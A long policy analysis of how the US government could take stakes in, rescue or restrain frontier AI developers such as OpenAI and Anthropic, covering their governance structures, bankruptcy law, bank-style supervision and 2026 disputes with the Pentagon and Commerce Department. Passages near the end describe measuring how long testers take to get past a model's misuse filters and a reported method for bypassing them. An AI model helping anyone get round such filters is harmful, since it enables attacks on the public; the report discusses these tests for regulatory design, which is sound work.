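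Congress has expressly allowed only a few agencies to hold shares in companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. They include the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests abroad, and the Small Business Administration. For most other deals, the Trump administration relies on the CHIPS Act, the Defense Production Act and other supply-chain laws. Even so, the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, counted government stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

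These methods would work poorly on a frontier developer. Anthropic and OpenAI are not waiting for large federal grants that officials could convert into shares, and an American buyer would not need foreign-investment approval. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a Pentagon unit can make deals worth up to $200 billion. If the unit spent all of that on new shares in a developer worth $1.25 trillion before the purchase, it would own just under 14%.

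### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

In 2026 politicians and AI executives proposed public stakes in healthy AI companies, mainly to share the profits. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in April. In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman wanted each leading AI company to give the government 5% of its shares (cited in Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Hill and Menke value such a gift from six companies, including Google and Nvidia, at about $800 billion (*El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*). Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

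A 5% holding would let the government take part in shareholder meetings but give it little other control. In June, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger stake. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require companies with more than $200 million of yearly AI revenue to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of the company. It covers businesses that make AI chips or run AI data centres as well as developers. Because the fund would receive half of every class of shares, founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes.

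The fund would pay nothing for the shares, so a developer would gain no cash. Someone who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

A commission of seven people would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors as the votes allowed. Those directors would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare, fair competition, the environment and the company's solvency, even when this reduced profits, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. Half the votes would be enough to block any proposal, and often enough to win, because many other shareholders do not vote.

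This is much more control than the government had over the banks, but the bill would make a cash shortage harder to solve. Whenever a company issued new shares, including shares for its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion, already half-owned by the fund, sold $100 billion of new shares to investors. The company would then be worth $1.1 trillion. The fund would still own half, so its stake would rise from $500 billion to $550 billion. The existing private shareholders' stake would fall from $500 billion to $450 billion, a loss of 50 cents for every dollar the company raised.

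The bill would also weaken two likely rescuers, corporate investors and the fund. It would require AI companies to separate from other businesses within 90 days and bar companies with other kinds of business from holding shares in a developer. Read literally, that would stop Amazon, which also runs shops, from keeping its stake in Anthropic. Another clause forbids using the fund to save an insolvent AI company. Since shareholders lose most of their influence once a company is bankrupt, the public would have less control over a developer after it failed than while it was healthy.

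The bill had "virtually no chance" of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, an AFP report. Democrats have since won control of Congress, but the bill would still need the president's signature or a veto override.

Trump has been more open to small stakes. In June he said a partnership between AI companies and the public "would be a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reported that he also said he had discussed it with the companies, which surprised some of them. When TIME asked him in the autumn whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

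By early December, the government had not reached a deal with either company. Officials were discussing a stake in Nvidia instead, but had not raised the idea with the company. CoinGape's *White House Backs Trump's Idea of a US Government Stake in Nvidia* (2026) points out that it is unclear what the government could offer a business that needs no grants. The same problem applies to any developer with plenty of cash.

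Officials have meanwhile obtained safety promises without buying anything. On 3 December the signatories of the White House accord on AI, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The accord is voluntary, but it covers how developers manage dangerous models, which the Intel deal's terms would not have covered if applied to a developer.

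### Buying a developer after a collapse

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued for full public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They write that the two developers may never earn enough, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, rivals' models perform much alike, and open-source and Chinese competitors give similar ones away. If investors give up, they want the government to take over both companies and keep their products available, because the public finds them useful.

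One proposal would split each company in two. Its research and product teams would become something like the national laboratories, which do government research in nuclear physics and other fields. Local or regional bodies would run its data centres as regulated utilities, like electricity or water companies. Shareholders and executives would get no generous payout.

The government would buy when the shares were cheap, which fits the arithmetic above. Anthropic's November listing showed that investors have not given up so far, but it does not refute Schneier and Sanders, who describe what to do if the market turns.

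The economic argument for buying a developer relies partly on free models being nearly as good as the developer's own. If they are, the public would lose little if the developer closed. The case for buying is stronger if the developer's models are much better than the free ones, but then investors are less likely to abandon it.

Staffing is a bigger weakness. Schneier and Sanders would set pay at civil service levels and let dissatisfied employees leave. Most US civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, and the best AI researchers can earn many times that elsewhere. The new laboratory could lose the people it was created to keep if other developers were still in business, though more of them would probably stay if the whole industry had collapsed.

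Schneier and Sanders also want "democratic oversight" to make models responsive to the public. This oversight would need the same safeguards against political interference as a conservatorship.

### Would a government regulate a company it owned?

Suppose the government owned 5% of a developer worth $1.3 trillion, a stake of $65 billion. If a regulator then withdrew an unsafe model and the share price fell by 20%, the Treasury would lose $13 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even a small stake would give the government a reason to help AI companies grow. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government in this position to a referee with a stake in one of the teams.

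The Sanders bill would make the conflict much larger, because strict safety rules could directly reduce payments to voters. Sanders expects a fund worth nearly $7 trillion to pay out 5% a year, or more than $1,000 for every American, according to the Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). If those rules cut the value of AI companies by 10%, each person's payment would fall by about $100. People who had come to rely on the payments would notice the cut, even though Sanders says the public cannot lose money because it would pay nothing for the shares.

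Governments already profit from successful companies through tax. If a developer made $100 billion in profit, federal corporation tax would take about $21 billion. A 5% shareholder's portion of the remaining $79 billion would be about $4 billion, so the stake would add less than a fifth to the government's existing financial interest. But owning shares in one developer gives the government a reason to favour it over competitors, because the shares gain only if that company does well, whereas the government can still collect tax from a rival that takes its customers. Altman's plan for the government to take 5% of every leading company would reduce that favouritism, though not the government's interest in the whole industry's growth.

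Past rescues give mixed evidence on whether government ownership weakens regulation. In July 2010, while the Treasury was still a large shareholder in Citigroup, the Securities and Exchange Commission made the bank pay $75 million for misleading investors about its mortgage holdings. The penalty was small next to the roughly $12 billion the government made on Citigroup, but it shows that an independent agency can act against a company the Treasury partly owns. In 2010, when the government was GM's main shareholder, the road-safety regulator decided not to open a formal investigation into airbag failures in GM cars. GM later linked the failures to a faulty ignition switch and more than 100 deaths. Government ownership probably doesn't explain the decision, because the regulator had made the same one in 2007, before the government owned any GM shares.

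These cases are too few to settle the question, and neither regulator faced a decision that could have destroyed much of the company's value. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw a developer's main model would face more pressure. The president might also have a personal interest. Trump holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, according to CBS News, though the White House says outside managers control his investments.

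*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes putting any public stake in a separate fund to keep the government's roles as shareholder, regulator and customer apart. The ministries that regulate or buy AI would have no part in running the fund. Its votes would be capped or suspended, and the company would get no protection from competition law, liability or safety rules. Kalash also proposes negotiating rights that would apply if a developer fails, such as a duty to keep serving public agencies and a copy of essential safety documents held by a third party.

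The separate fund would reduce the conflict because the government would give up control, so it would not help a government that wanted to make a developer safer by voting its shares. The rights that apply if the developer fails would be more useful, and officials could write them into a loan or a supply contract without buying any shares.

A golden share also gives the government no profit motive, because it pays nothing. In an AI developer, it could let the government veto publishing a dangerous model's weights, moving them abroad or selling them to a buyer that had not passed a security inspection. But a veto can only stop a decision, so it could not make the developer hire more guards, repair a faulty filter or keep paying its security staff when the money ran out.

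## Do nonprofit, public-benefit and trust structures stand in the way?

In 2008 officials negotiated with boards that owed their duties to the company and its shareholders. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a nonprofit or a trust chooses most or all of the directors, who must also consider the public. A rescuer would need the agreement of more people, though some of them might support the rescue.

Both developers are Delaware public benefit corporations, though their structures otherwise differ. Such a company makes profits for shareholders like any other, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter.

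### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Such a high cap would rarely have put off a rescuer. The bigger obstacle was that the subsidiary was run by the nonprofit's board, whose members investors could not elect.

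On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped profits with ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. The foundation also holds special shares that let it appoint and remove all the company's directors.

OpenAI could not safely have made this change against the wishes of two state attorneys general, who can sue to stop the misuse of a charity's assets. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, OpenAI's legal home, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its offices, agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI gave them written undertakings. The main ones were:

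- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including a halt to the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.
- Within a year, the foundation would have at least two directors, including that chair, who did not sit on the company's board.
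- OpenAI would stay in California and warn the Delaware attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

The fourth undertaking is modest because almost all of the foundation's other directors can also run the company, so the foundation will rarely overrule a decision the same people have just made. The undertakings could also change. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure make a stock-market listing difficult.

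### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's charter divides power between the company's founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust's early form, in which special shares let it elect a gradually increasing number of directors. One current trustee, Ben Bernanke, ran the Fed during the 2008 rescues.

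The founders' power is more recent. In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer compared Anthropic's seven draft prospectuses and found that the first had no special share for the founders. A later draft added one that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, however many other shares Anthropic sells. Anthropic's revised prospectus, published before its November listing, kept both powers, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

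| Holder | Power | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (one Class T share) | Elects three of seven directors and nominates a fourth | No expiry date |
| Seven founders (one Class F share) | 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the other three directors | When fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| Public investors (Class A) | Share the other 49.9% | No expiry date |
| Employees (Class E) | Vote on a few specified matters | A holder who joins a competitor loses the shares |
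| Business partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | No vote, except where the law requires one | Generally become Class A when sold to an outsider |

Anthropic told investors that the trust elects a majority of the board, but it cannot fill the fourth seat alone. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press (AP) article on Boston 25 News, reports that the board's nominating committee must agree to that director's appointment or removal, and that the founders are likely to control the committee. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the AP that the trustees might therefore be unable to remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's filing also gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

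The trust may not have final control over its own powers. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end it, according to Fortune. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and expects the trust to take control once enough founders have left. A rescuer with the trustees' support would therefore still need the founders' support, at least for now.

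### New shares and the exchange's rules

Anthropic's Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote. If the government held 79.9% of them, the same proportion as its stake in AIG, it would have only 39.9% of the vote, and the founders could still outvote it.

This would change if the founders deadlocked. Each founder still in the group has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and without a majority the share generally follows the split among Class A holders. A government with 79.9% of Class A would then effectively have 79.9% of the whole vote, and could elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

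A government that wanted AIG-style control from the start would have to persuade the founders to give up their share. Under Delaware law, holders of a class of shares usually get a separate vote on any charter change that would weaken that class's powers. Anthropic would also need a shareholder vote if its charter did not already authorise enough new shares. Otherwise the board could probably issue them, as it could before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, found that the earlier charter required only a simple majority of directors to issue shares, though some issues could trigger protections for existing investors.

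Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, also normally requires a shareholder vote before a company sells a controlling stake, or sells new shares equal to 20% or more of the company at a discount in a private deal. The exchange can waive the vote if the delay would seriously threaten the company's survival. The company's audit committee must approve the exception, and the company must write to shareholders at least ten days before issuing the shares.

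The New York Stock Exchange has a similar exception, which Bear Stearns used to sell new shares to JPMorgan without a shareholder vote. At Anthropic, the waiver would save time but not settle a dispute, because the founders could win the vote if they supported the deal and use their influence on the board if they did not. A short government loan could cover the ten days. OpenAI will not face these rules until it lists its shares.

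The waiver does not cover Nasdaq's separate rule against new share issues that unfairly reduce existing investors' voting rights. A government that asked for far more votes than its money would normally buy might also need Nasdaq to agree to those voting terms.

A government that only wanted to supply cash would find this easier. It could buy Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares, which have the same financial rights as Class A shares, without changing who controls the company. That would resemble the 2008 bank programme, though Class N shares pay no fixed dividend and rank behind every creditor. The government could also buy ordinary shares in OpenAI without affecting the foundation's power to choose directors.

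### Mergers

Buying new shares, as JPMorgan did at Bear Stearns, would not let a buyer overcome opposition from Anthropic's founders, because new shares cannot reduce the founders' 50.1% of voting rights. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors the structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover bid more difficult.

A merger would need the approval of Anthropic's board and then its shareholders, so in practice it would need the founders' support. The founders owned about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September, roughly a tenth of the company, and have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A higher price would therefore matter less to them than it did to Bear Stearns's shareholders, and they might care more about the buyer's plans for the models.

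The founders' departure could let a buyer control Anthropic's shareholder votes but not its board. If five of the seven left as the company failed and also gave up their places in the founders' group, their special share would disappear after 90 days, and Class A holders would then decide the general votes. But the board would split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. If one of the three seats outside the trust's control came up each year, a buyer with every Class A vote would need three elections to win them all, and the trust would still choose the rest.

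At OpenAI, the foundation could stop a merger by replacing the directors who supported it. The buyer would also have to go back to the attorneys general if it wanted to drop either of two promises: to keep OpenAI in California and to preserve the safety committee's power to halt a release. A buyer that kept both promises might complete the merger much faster.

Public benefit status gives directors more freedom to choose between buyers. Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong owner for a forum of public debate, but his price was so high that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could take concerns about a buyer's suitability into account and so, at an AI developer, could prefer a buyer that promised to keep the security team.

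### Agreeing to a takeover

A conservatorship law modelled on the 2008 statute would let a company's board consent to conservatorship. At Anthropic, four of the seven directors would probably be enough if all seven voted. Trustees who favoured a takeover could replace the three directors they elect, but would still need the vote of one other director. The OpenAI Foundation could replace OpenAI's whole board, so officials who persuaded the foundation could get consent even if the existing directors refused.

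The vetoes would matter less once a conservator had taken over, because a law worded like the 2008 statute would also give the conservator the shareholders' powers. That would suspend the voting rights of the trust and the founders at Anthropic, and of the foundation at OpenAI.

OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the foundation, a separate organisation that the conservator would not be running, so it could still meet but might have no way to make the conservator obey. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of company directors, so it would lose its powers when they lost theirs. Congress could avoid both results by requiring the conservator to follow a safety committee's order to stop a release unless a second agency overruled the order.

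Each rescue tool would affect the safeguards differently:

| Tool | What would happen to the foundation's, trust's and founders' powers |
|---|---|
| Government share purchase | They would continue unless the holders agreed to give them up |
| Merger | They would end unless the buyer agreed to keep them |
| Conservatorship | The conservator would probably take them over until it left |
| Chapter 11 reorganisation | They would continue until the court approved a plan that cancelled the old shares |
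| Sale of the weights in bankruptcy | They would stay with the old company, and the buyer would get the models without them |

The last row is the most worrying for safety. A company's charter binds its directors, but the model weights can be transferred out of the company. loops found that Anthropic's earlier charter required it to tell the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trustees could act through their directors. In a bankruptcy, directors could delay a sale or argue against a bidder, but the judge would decide.

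### When a charity goes bankrupt

US bankruptcy law gives charities extra protection from creditors. Under section 303 of the Bankruptcy Code, creditors cannot force a company into bankruptcy if it is "not a moneyed, business, or commercial corporation". If a charity files for Chapter 11, creditors generally cannot turn the case into a liquidation without its consent.

Since 2005 the Bankruptcy Code has also allowed a bankrupt charity to transfer property only in line with the state laws that would apply outside bankruptcy. If the sale of a charity's hospital needs state approval, for instance, it still needs that approval after the bankruptcy filing, and the state's attorney general may appear in court.

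A state attorney general's power over the sale of nonprofit assets has limits in bankruptcy. Verity Health System, a nonprofit hospital group in California, went bankrupt in 2018 and agreed to sell four hospitals. The state's attorney general approved the sale but attached conditions that the buyer rejected. In 2019 a bankruptcy judge ruled that the buyer could take the hospitals free of those conditions. The sale collapsed anyway, and one of the hospitals closed early the next year.

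These rules would protect the OpenAI Foundation but not the company that builds the models. OpenAI Group is a business corporation, so unpaid suppliers could force it into bankruptcy, and it could sell its model weights without following charity law. As a shareholder, the foundation would be paid last and would probably receive nothing. If the foundation itself went bankrupt, charity law would restrict who could buy its special shares, but the foundation does not sign the computing contracts and is much less likely to fail. Anthropic has no charity above it, and its creditors could force it into bankruptcy like any other company.

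The foundation would still have some influence for a while, because courts usually let shareholders elect directors during a Chapter 11 case unless they clearly abuse the right. The foundation could install directors who cared more about security, but those directors would also have to manage the company for its creditors.

An attorney general could also try to enforce OpenAI's undertakings during the bankruptcy case. The exception for safety regulators described earlier would probably help if the attorney general sought an order to halt a dangerous release. The company might reply that the undertakings are a contract, which a bankrupt company can sometimes abandon. No court has decided the question.

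### Duties to creditors

While a Delaware company is solvent, its creditors have to rely on their contracts. Once it is insolvent, they can sue its directors on the company's behalf for breaching their duties to it. The Delaware Supreme Court set out this rule in *Gheewalla* (2007), and held that creditors cannot sue the directors directly for harm to themselves. Directors do not have to close an insolvent company immediately, and may keep it trading if they honestly believe this will increase its value.

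The position is less clear at a public benefit corporation. The statute requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, but it does not mention creditors. Creditors might take the shareholders' place once the shares are worthless, or they might count among the people affected, along with customers and potential victims of the company's models. Under either reading, directors must still consider the public benefit. The courts have had little reason to settle the question, and the public benefit corporations that listed before Anthropic, such as Warby Parker, were far smaller.

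If the insolvent developer in the bankruptcy example sold its model before filing, its directors could face the same three bidders. At an ordinary company, creditors would argue that directors who chose the research consortium, the safest buyer, over the investment fund had wasted $10 billion. At a public benefit corporation, the directors could answer that they had weighed the danger. The statute protects an informed decision by directors with no personal interest in it, if a person of sound judgement could have approved it.

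That defence would protect the directors more than the sale. If the developer soon went bankrupt, a trustee could still sue the consortium for underpaying, and the law allowing such suits has no exception for public benefit. The consortium would therefore want proof that it had paid a fair price, or a government promise to cover the claim. The directors would have less freedom in a bankruptcy auction, because a judge would have to approve their choice.

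### Would the structures slow a rescue?

These structures could slow a rescue. AIG's directors could accept the Fed's terms without anyone else's agreement. A buyer of Anthropic would need the agreement of its directors and founders, and would also want the trustees' support. A buyer of OpenAI would need the agreement of the company's directors and the foundation, and might have to satisfy officials in two states. Any of these parties could ask for more time while the company ran out of cash.

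Anthropic's structure is also meant to resist outsiders. The company has long worried about authoritarians gaining control of AI, and its defences apply equally to a government that wants to lock up a dangerous model and one that wants to use it.

The decision at Anthropic would rest with at most 17 people: seven directors, the five founders who are not directors, and five trustees. Officials could talk to them all in an evening. Bear Stearns's scattered shareholders could hold out for more money, but Anthropic's founders can outvote its public investors, and its trustees gain nothing from a higher price. The main risk is that the founders and trustees disagree with each other.

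The trust that held the government's AIG shares is a precedent for working through independent trustees. A government that wanted influence over Anthropic without owning it could offer a loan on condition that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed directors with security experience. The trust already has the power to appoint directors, and its trustees could refuse if they thought the government was acting for political reasons.

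### What the state could use

State officials could use OpenAI's structure to press for a rescue as well as to block one. The foundation's 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. If the foundation's directors rejected a fair rescue out of loyalty to the company's managers and the stake became worthless, an attorney general could accuse them of wasting the charity's main asset. No state official could have made that claim in 2008 against the directors of Lehman or AIG, whose shareholders had to protect their own interests.

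The undertakings could also help a rescuer set conditions. Suppose the Treasury offered OpenAI a loan on condition that it withdraw a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety or security, so they could accept the condition more easily than directors of an ordinary company, who would have to weigh the lost sales. An attorney general could also remind OpenAI's directors of this duty.

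Still, the attorneys general have much weaker control than regulators had over banks. The Fed and the FDIC had examiners, access to the books and power to remove managers, while an attorney general would have to ask a court for help. The two who reached the agreement with OpenAI represent states, and could disagree with each other or with the federal government. A federal rescuer in a hurry might see them as another obstacle, and Congress could override them in a conservatorship law.

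The state has fewer legal tools for dealing with Anthropic. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a company's charter for abusing its powers, but revocation is poorly suited to keeping a service running. The public benefit duty is also hard for outsiders to enforce, because only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the public benefit against other interests. At a listed company, those shareholders must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

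For Anthropic the lower figure is $2 million, since 2% of a company worth $1.3 trillion would be $26 billion. A government that bought $2 million of shares could therefore ask a court to rule that the directors had ignored the public benefit, for example by cutting the security team to pay for more computers. The government would probably lose if the directors had properly considered the public benefit. The lawsuit would also take months, so it would be of little use against a company about to run out of money.

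## What can be done when the developer is solvent but dangerous?

A well-funded developer with an unsafe model could refuse any loan, investment or merger that officials proposed because, unlike AIG in 2008, it would not need their money. To make it change course, officials would need a legal power that works without its consent. Bank supervisors have several such powers and can use them while a bank is still solvent.

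### How bank supervisors act early

Section 1818 of US banking law lets a supervisor charge a bank with an unsafe practice, hold a hearing and order the bank to stop. The supervisor can also make the bank correct the damage, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The order normally takes effect 30 days after the bank receives it. If waiting could seriously weaken the bank, the supervisor can issue an immediate temporary order, and the bank has ten days to ask a judge to suspend it. Supervisors can also fine a bank, remove its managers or, as a last resort, end its deposit insurance.

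Congress added automatic steps in 1991 because supervisors had let many failing lenders stay open in the 1980s and lose more money. Section 1831o of the U.S. Code sorts banks into five groups by their capital, the shareholders' stake that absorbs losses. The invented bank at the start had $100 million of assets and $8 million of capital. This is what would happen as its home loans lost value, judged by capital as a share of assets, the simplest of the official measures:

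| Loss on loans | Capital left | Share of assets | Group | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 million | 8% | Well capitalised | None |
| $4.5 million | $3.5 million | 3.7% | Undercapitalised | The bank must write a recovery plan and limit its growth |
| $5.5 million | $2.5 million | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised | The supervisor must also take a step such as forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers |
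| $6.5 million | $1.5 million | 1.6% | Critically undercapitalised | A conservator or receiver takes over within 90 days, unless officials agree on a better course |

In the last row, the bank still has $1.5 million more than it owes, so officials can take over before depositors lose anything. If a bank has adequate capital but is in unsafe condition, supervisors can also apply some of these restrictions after giving it notice and a chance to be heard.

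Section 1821(c)(5) lists the grounds for seizing a bank. As with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, several concern conduct, such as hiding records, and a money laundering conviction also counts. Under *12 USC 203*, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, can appoint a conservator on any of these grounds without prior notice or a hearing. The bank has 20 days to challenge the decision in court.

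The system can still miss a danger that it does not measure. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until the week it failed in March 2023, although its supervisors had 31 unresolved criticisms of how it was run. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The supervisors had the power to act earlier, but no rule required them to.

### What would play the part of the capital ratio?

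Capital is a useful trigger because supervisors calculate it the same way for every bank, it usually falls before customers are hurt, and a bank can raise it by fixing the problem. An AI regulator would struggle to find one number with all three features. Training compute is easy to check, but it would stay the same however well the developer guarded the model. The number of security incidents reflects real failures, but it rises only after something has gone wrong.

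The closest match to a bank capital requirement would compare what a model can do with how well its developer protects it from misuse. A regulator could measure how many hours skilled testers need to get past a model's filters and extract help with a serious attack, then require more hours for more capable models, just as banks need more capital for riskier loans. A developer could improve its score by repairing the filters.

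But the score could collapse overnight, which a bank's capital rarely does. A model that resisted testers for 2,000 hours might fail in two hours once someone published a working method. Testers also differ in skill, so the regulator would need the same team, or teams of known ability, to test every developer.

Tests also raise false alarms. Suppose developers release 40 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. On average it would flag 1.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about half the alarms would be wrong. If a second team repeated the test by a different method with the same accuracy, about 94% of the models that failed both tests would be dangerous. The first failure should therefore lead to a reversible measure, such as limiting the model to vetted customers, and only a second failure should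 lead to withdrawal.

### What governments have done to solvent companies

Governments have acted against solvent technology companies several times since 2025, without any ladder of this kind:

| Measure | Legal basis | Duration | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch order over the chip maker Nexperia | Goods Availability Act of 1952 | 30 September to 19 November 2025 | A court separately suspended the chief executive |
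| US ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | None, as the government later conceded | From 27 February 2026 until an injunction on 26 March | Struck down in August |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | Two procurement laws | Since March 2026 | One designation struck down, the other upheld |
| US restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | 12 to 30 June 2026 | No ruling |
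| US request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | No published order | Summer 2026 | No ruling |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, agreed in July 2025 to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for such work.

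On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry, to compel it. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the threats were contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

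Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department formally designated Anthropic a few days later.

The government's spending gave it little leverage, since $100 million a year is about 0.15% of Anthropic's sales at the latest rate. The ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was a much bigger threat. Amazon and Google both work for the military, and Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have stopped them from renting computers to Anthropic.

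Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond first. The law in that case, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms was not sabotage. The government had at first suggested that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but dropped the claim after the company explained that it could not access models already running on military systems.

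The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued, because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A rich developer may therefore have more trouble getting urgent help from a judge than a company that the same order would bankrupt.

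On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers suppliers who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority read this to include an honest company that builds limits into its model. The question, according to the ruling, was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a future version of Claude would refuse a military task. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law treated a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

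The designation still keeps Claude out of Defense Department work, but not out of the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

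The department had a legitimate interest in buying a model that would do what it asked, and Lin agreed that it could choose another supplier. But it went much further, and its purpose was to remove safeguards. The designation did nothing to make Claude safer for anyone outside the military. The evidence in the California case supports Lin's view that the wider measures punished a disagreement. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat wrote to its chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

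### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

The next dispute concerned a possible danger to the public. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States. The company withdrew both models from all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

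Officials feared that people could bypass the filters that stop Fable from helping hackers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details, and the government had described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood that the method involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. This account comes from a company that was losing sales, and the government does not appear to have published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the danger was.

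On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, and to work with the government on how it releases future models. The department kept the right to bring the controls back, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Anthropic also added filters that send more requests about hacking to an older model.

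No judge reviewed the order, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. A lawsuit would have been difficult because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the order violated the Constitution or exceeded the export statute.

The order worked quickly, and the filters and reporting promises that followed may have reduced the risk. But export controls are badly suited to domestic safety. If Anthropic had been able to check every customer's nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital lost it.

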